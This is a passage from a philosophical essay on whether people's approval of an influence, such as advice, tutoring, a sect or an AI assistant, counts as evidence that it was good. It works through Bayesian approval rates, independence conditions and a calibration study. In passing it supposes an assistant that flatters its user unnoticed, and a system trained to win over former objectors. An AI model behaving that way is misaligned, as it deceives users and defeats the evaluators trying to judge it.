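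The Internet Encyclopedia's article reports a similar point by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. If our eyesight were wrong at random, we would notice, because it would give us many inconsistent beliefs. Consistency is therefore some evidence against random error. But the article replies that eyesight could also be wrong systematically, and then we would go on trusting it.

When one party arranges all of a person's judgments, any errors are likely to be systematic. A sect can give a recruit his principles, stories that illustrate them, friends who live by them and an explanation for any doubts he may have. Because the sect is so thorough, his views may fit together better than the nurse's do. But they would fit together just as well if the sect's teachings were false, so their agreement is not evidence that the teachings are true.

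An influencer can have this effect without controlling everything. Ines's adviser strengthened only two of her commitments, and that was enough to decide the outcome. The evaluator has to ask where the judgments that support a verdict came from, and can ignore most of the others.

### How much an approval is worth

An evaluator can ask how much more often a judge approves of good influences than of bad ones, instead of asking whether the judge is free of influence. Suppose 50 influences are good and 50 are bad, and the judge approves of 80 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones. The judge then approves of 40 good influences and 10 bad ones, so an approval raises the chance that an influence was good from 50 to 80 percent.

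The table compares this judge with two others, using invented approval rates and the same even odds.

| Approves of good influences | Approves of bad influences | Chance it was good, if the judge approves | Chance it was bad, if the judge disapproves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 76% | 51% | 55% |
| 98% | 90% | 52% | 83% |

In general, if $a_G$ is the approval rate for good influences and $a_B$ the rate for bad ones, then

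$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{approval})}{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{approval})} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} \times \frac{a_G}{a_B}.$$

The last fraction measures how strong the evidence is. It is 4 for the judge whose approval rates are 80 and 20 percent, but only about 1.05 for a judge whose rates are 80 and 76 percent. When the judge disapproves, the evaluator uses the judge's rejection rates instead.

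If bad influences won the approval of 70 percent of the people who would otherwise have objected to them, their approval rate would rise from 20 to 76 percent, while the rate for good influences stayed at 80 percent. Approval would then be almost worthless as evidence, but an evaluator who saw only the satisfied users of a good system would not notice the problem.

At rates of 98 and 90 percent, approval is also nearly useless as evidence, but disapproval is informative. The judge would object to only 1 of the 50 good influences and 5 of the 50 bad ones, so five in six objections would concern a bad influence. For the same reason, a company should take complaints seriously even when nearly all its customers are happy. But it can't rely on complaints to find every problem, just as the judge's objections would miss 45 of the 50 bad influences.

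Winning people over doesn't necessarily make the remaining objections less reliable. Suppose that good and bad influences win over the same share $s$ of the people who would have objected. If the objection rates start at 20 percent for good influences and 80 percent for bad ones, they fall to $0.2(1-s)$ and $0.8(1-s)$. Objections are still four times as common for bad influences, so an objection still makes it 80 percent likely that the influence was bad. Objections become less reliable when bad influences are better than good ones at winning people over, as in the table's middle row.

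The result also depends on what share of influences are good to begin with. If 90 percent are good, and people approve of 80 percent of the good ones and 76 percent of the bad ones, then about 90.5 percent of the approved influences will be good. Approval has added only half a percentage point. The approval rates that researchers have measured among patients and chatbot users don't show how much evidence an approval provides, because those studies didn't separately establish which people had undergone a good influence.

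The formula also shows why agreement, like that among Ines's advisers, means little unless the judges reached it separately. Suppose two friends each approve of 80 percent of good influences and 20 percent of bad ones. Starting from even odds, one friend's approval makes the odds 4 to 1 that an influence was good. If the other friend reached her view separately, her approval raises the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 percent. If she always repeats what the first friend said, the odds stay at 4 to 1, even if fifty more friends do the same. This arithmetic explains the difference between the nurse and the recruit.

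### Conditions for useful independence

An evaluator often won't know a judge's approval rates, but can look for anything likely to bring them closer together. This suggests three conditions for a usefully independent verdict:

- The influencer did not shape the judge.
- The influencer was not rewarded for the verdict.
- The verdict would have been different if the influence had been bad.

An influencer who shapes the judge can directly raise the judge's approval of a bad influence. Rewards for approval encourage the influencer to find other ways of raising it. A hospital that gets paid for high satisfaction scores could raise them without changing anyone's values by surveying patients on the day they go home, when they are happiest.

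The requirement that the verdict would have been different if the influence had been bad comes closest to what the evaluator needs to know. It resembles the sensitivity condition for knowledge proposed by the philosophers Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick, which says that someone knows a thing only if she would not have believed it had it been false. Critics object that this condition rules out some ordinary knowledge based on past experience, as the Internet Encyclopedia's article notes. The objection matters less here because the evaluator only needs to estimate how much less often the judge would approve of a bad influence than a good one. The philosophers' tests of how an approval arose can help with that estimate.

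| Judge | Did the influencer shape the judge? | Was it rewarded for approval? | Would a bad influence have changed the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luke, on his doctor's reminders | Hardly | Probably not | Yes, because he would notice missed doses |
| Alice, on her assistant | Yes | Yes, during training | Probably not |
| Ines's sister, on the adviser | No | Not for her approval | Probably, if she read the transcript |
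| Neighbours of the woman who left a strict religious community | No | No | No, because they would have objected anyway |

The neighbours are free of the influencer, but their verdict is worthless as evidence. In Williams's mathematics lessons, the teacher shapes the judges, but their verdict does count as evidence because they can check her results without her. The condition that the influencer has not shaped the judge is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient, and neither is the condition about rewards. Both are still useful because an evaluator can check them from records of contact and payment, whereas nobody can observe what the verdict would have been in other circumstances.

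The answer also depends on what kind of bad influence the evaluator is testing for. A user might quickly reject an assistant that was rude or booked the wrong flights, but never notice that an assistant was flattering him. His approval is then good evidence that the assistant is competent but poor evidence that it is honest.

### A calibration study

Researchers could estimate approval rates with a calibration study, much as they check a medical test on people whose diagnosis they already know. They would begin with influences they could classify as good or bad without asking whether anyone approved. These could include reminders that helped patients take the right medicine, tutoring that raised exam results, sales scripts that got people to pay more for the same loan, and promotions that left gamblers in debt.

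One team would use records of what happened to classify each influence as good or bad. Another team, without seeing the classifications, would ask the people affected whether each influence had been acceptable. The researchers would then calculate how often people approved of the good influences and how often they approved of the bad ones. They could calculate the same rates for the views people held beforehand, for outsiders' judgments, and for predictions of what a better-informed person would say, and then compare all four.

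The size of the study would depend on how well the judges can tell good influences from bad ones. A few dozen verdicts would be plenty to distinguish approval rates of 80 and 20 percent. Distinguishing 80 from 76 percent would take about 1,700 verdicts on good influences and as many on bad ones, and more if many of the verdicts concerned the same influence. The researchers would also have to include skilled influencers who want approval, because a study of only clumsy ones would make people look harder to win over than they are.

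The results might not carry over to other cases. Researchers can classify an overpriced loan more easily than a change in someone's religion, but people may also find it easier to recognize that the loan was bad for them. Approval could therefore be reliable evidence throughout the study and fail in the cases where evaluators most need it. A developer could also use the published rates to train a system that wins approval from the people who used to object, which would make the rates out of date.

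The circularity returns when researchers classify the influences. If they call an influence good because people approved of it, approval will predict goodness perfectly, and the study will have shown nothing. A milder version of this mistake is harder to notice. Suppose there are 100 good influences and 100 bad ones, and people approve of 80 of the good ones and 76 of the bad ones. The researchers mistake half of the 76 approved bad ones for good because the people affected seem so happy, and they label all the other influences correctly.

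| | Number | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually good | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Actually bad | 100 | 76 | 76% |
| Labelled good | 138 | 118 | 86% |
| Labelled bad | 62 | 38 | 61% |

The study would report a gap of 24 percentage points, six times the true one. The same thing could happen if the classifiers never saw the approvals but used the same assistant as the people they were studying.

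Classifiers who had no contact with the influencer would still use values they had learned from someone. Alston's argument suggests that this alone doesn't make their work worthless, since every investigation must rely on something unproved. Roxanne could test her gauge by draining the tank and measuring the fuel. She would have to trust her eyes and the measuring jug, but neither depends on the gauge. Similarly, researchers could classify an assistant's dietary advice using blood tests that its developers had no part in.

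Where people disagree about what is good, there is no independent measure to check approval against. Suppose researchers study attempts to persuade people to leave strict religious communities or to stay in them. Of those persuaded to leave, 70 percent approve of how others persuaded them, compared with 30 percent of those persuaded to stay. A researcher who thinks leaving is good will conclude that approval is a sign of good influence, while one who thinks staying is good will conclude from the same answers that it is a sign of bad influence. They might still agree that it is wrong to hide a relative's letters or invent a scandal about the elders, so the study could begin with cases like those.
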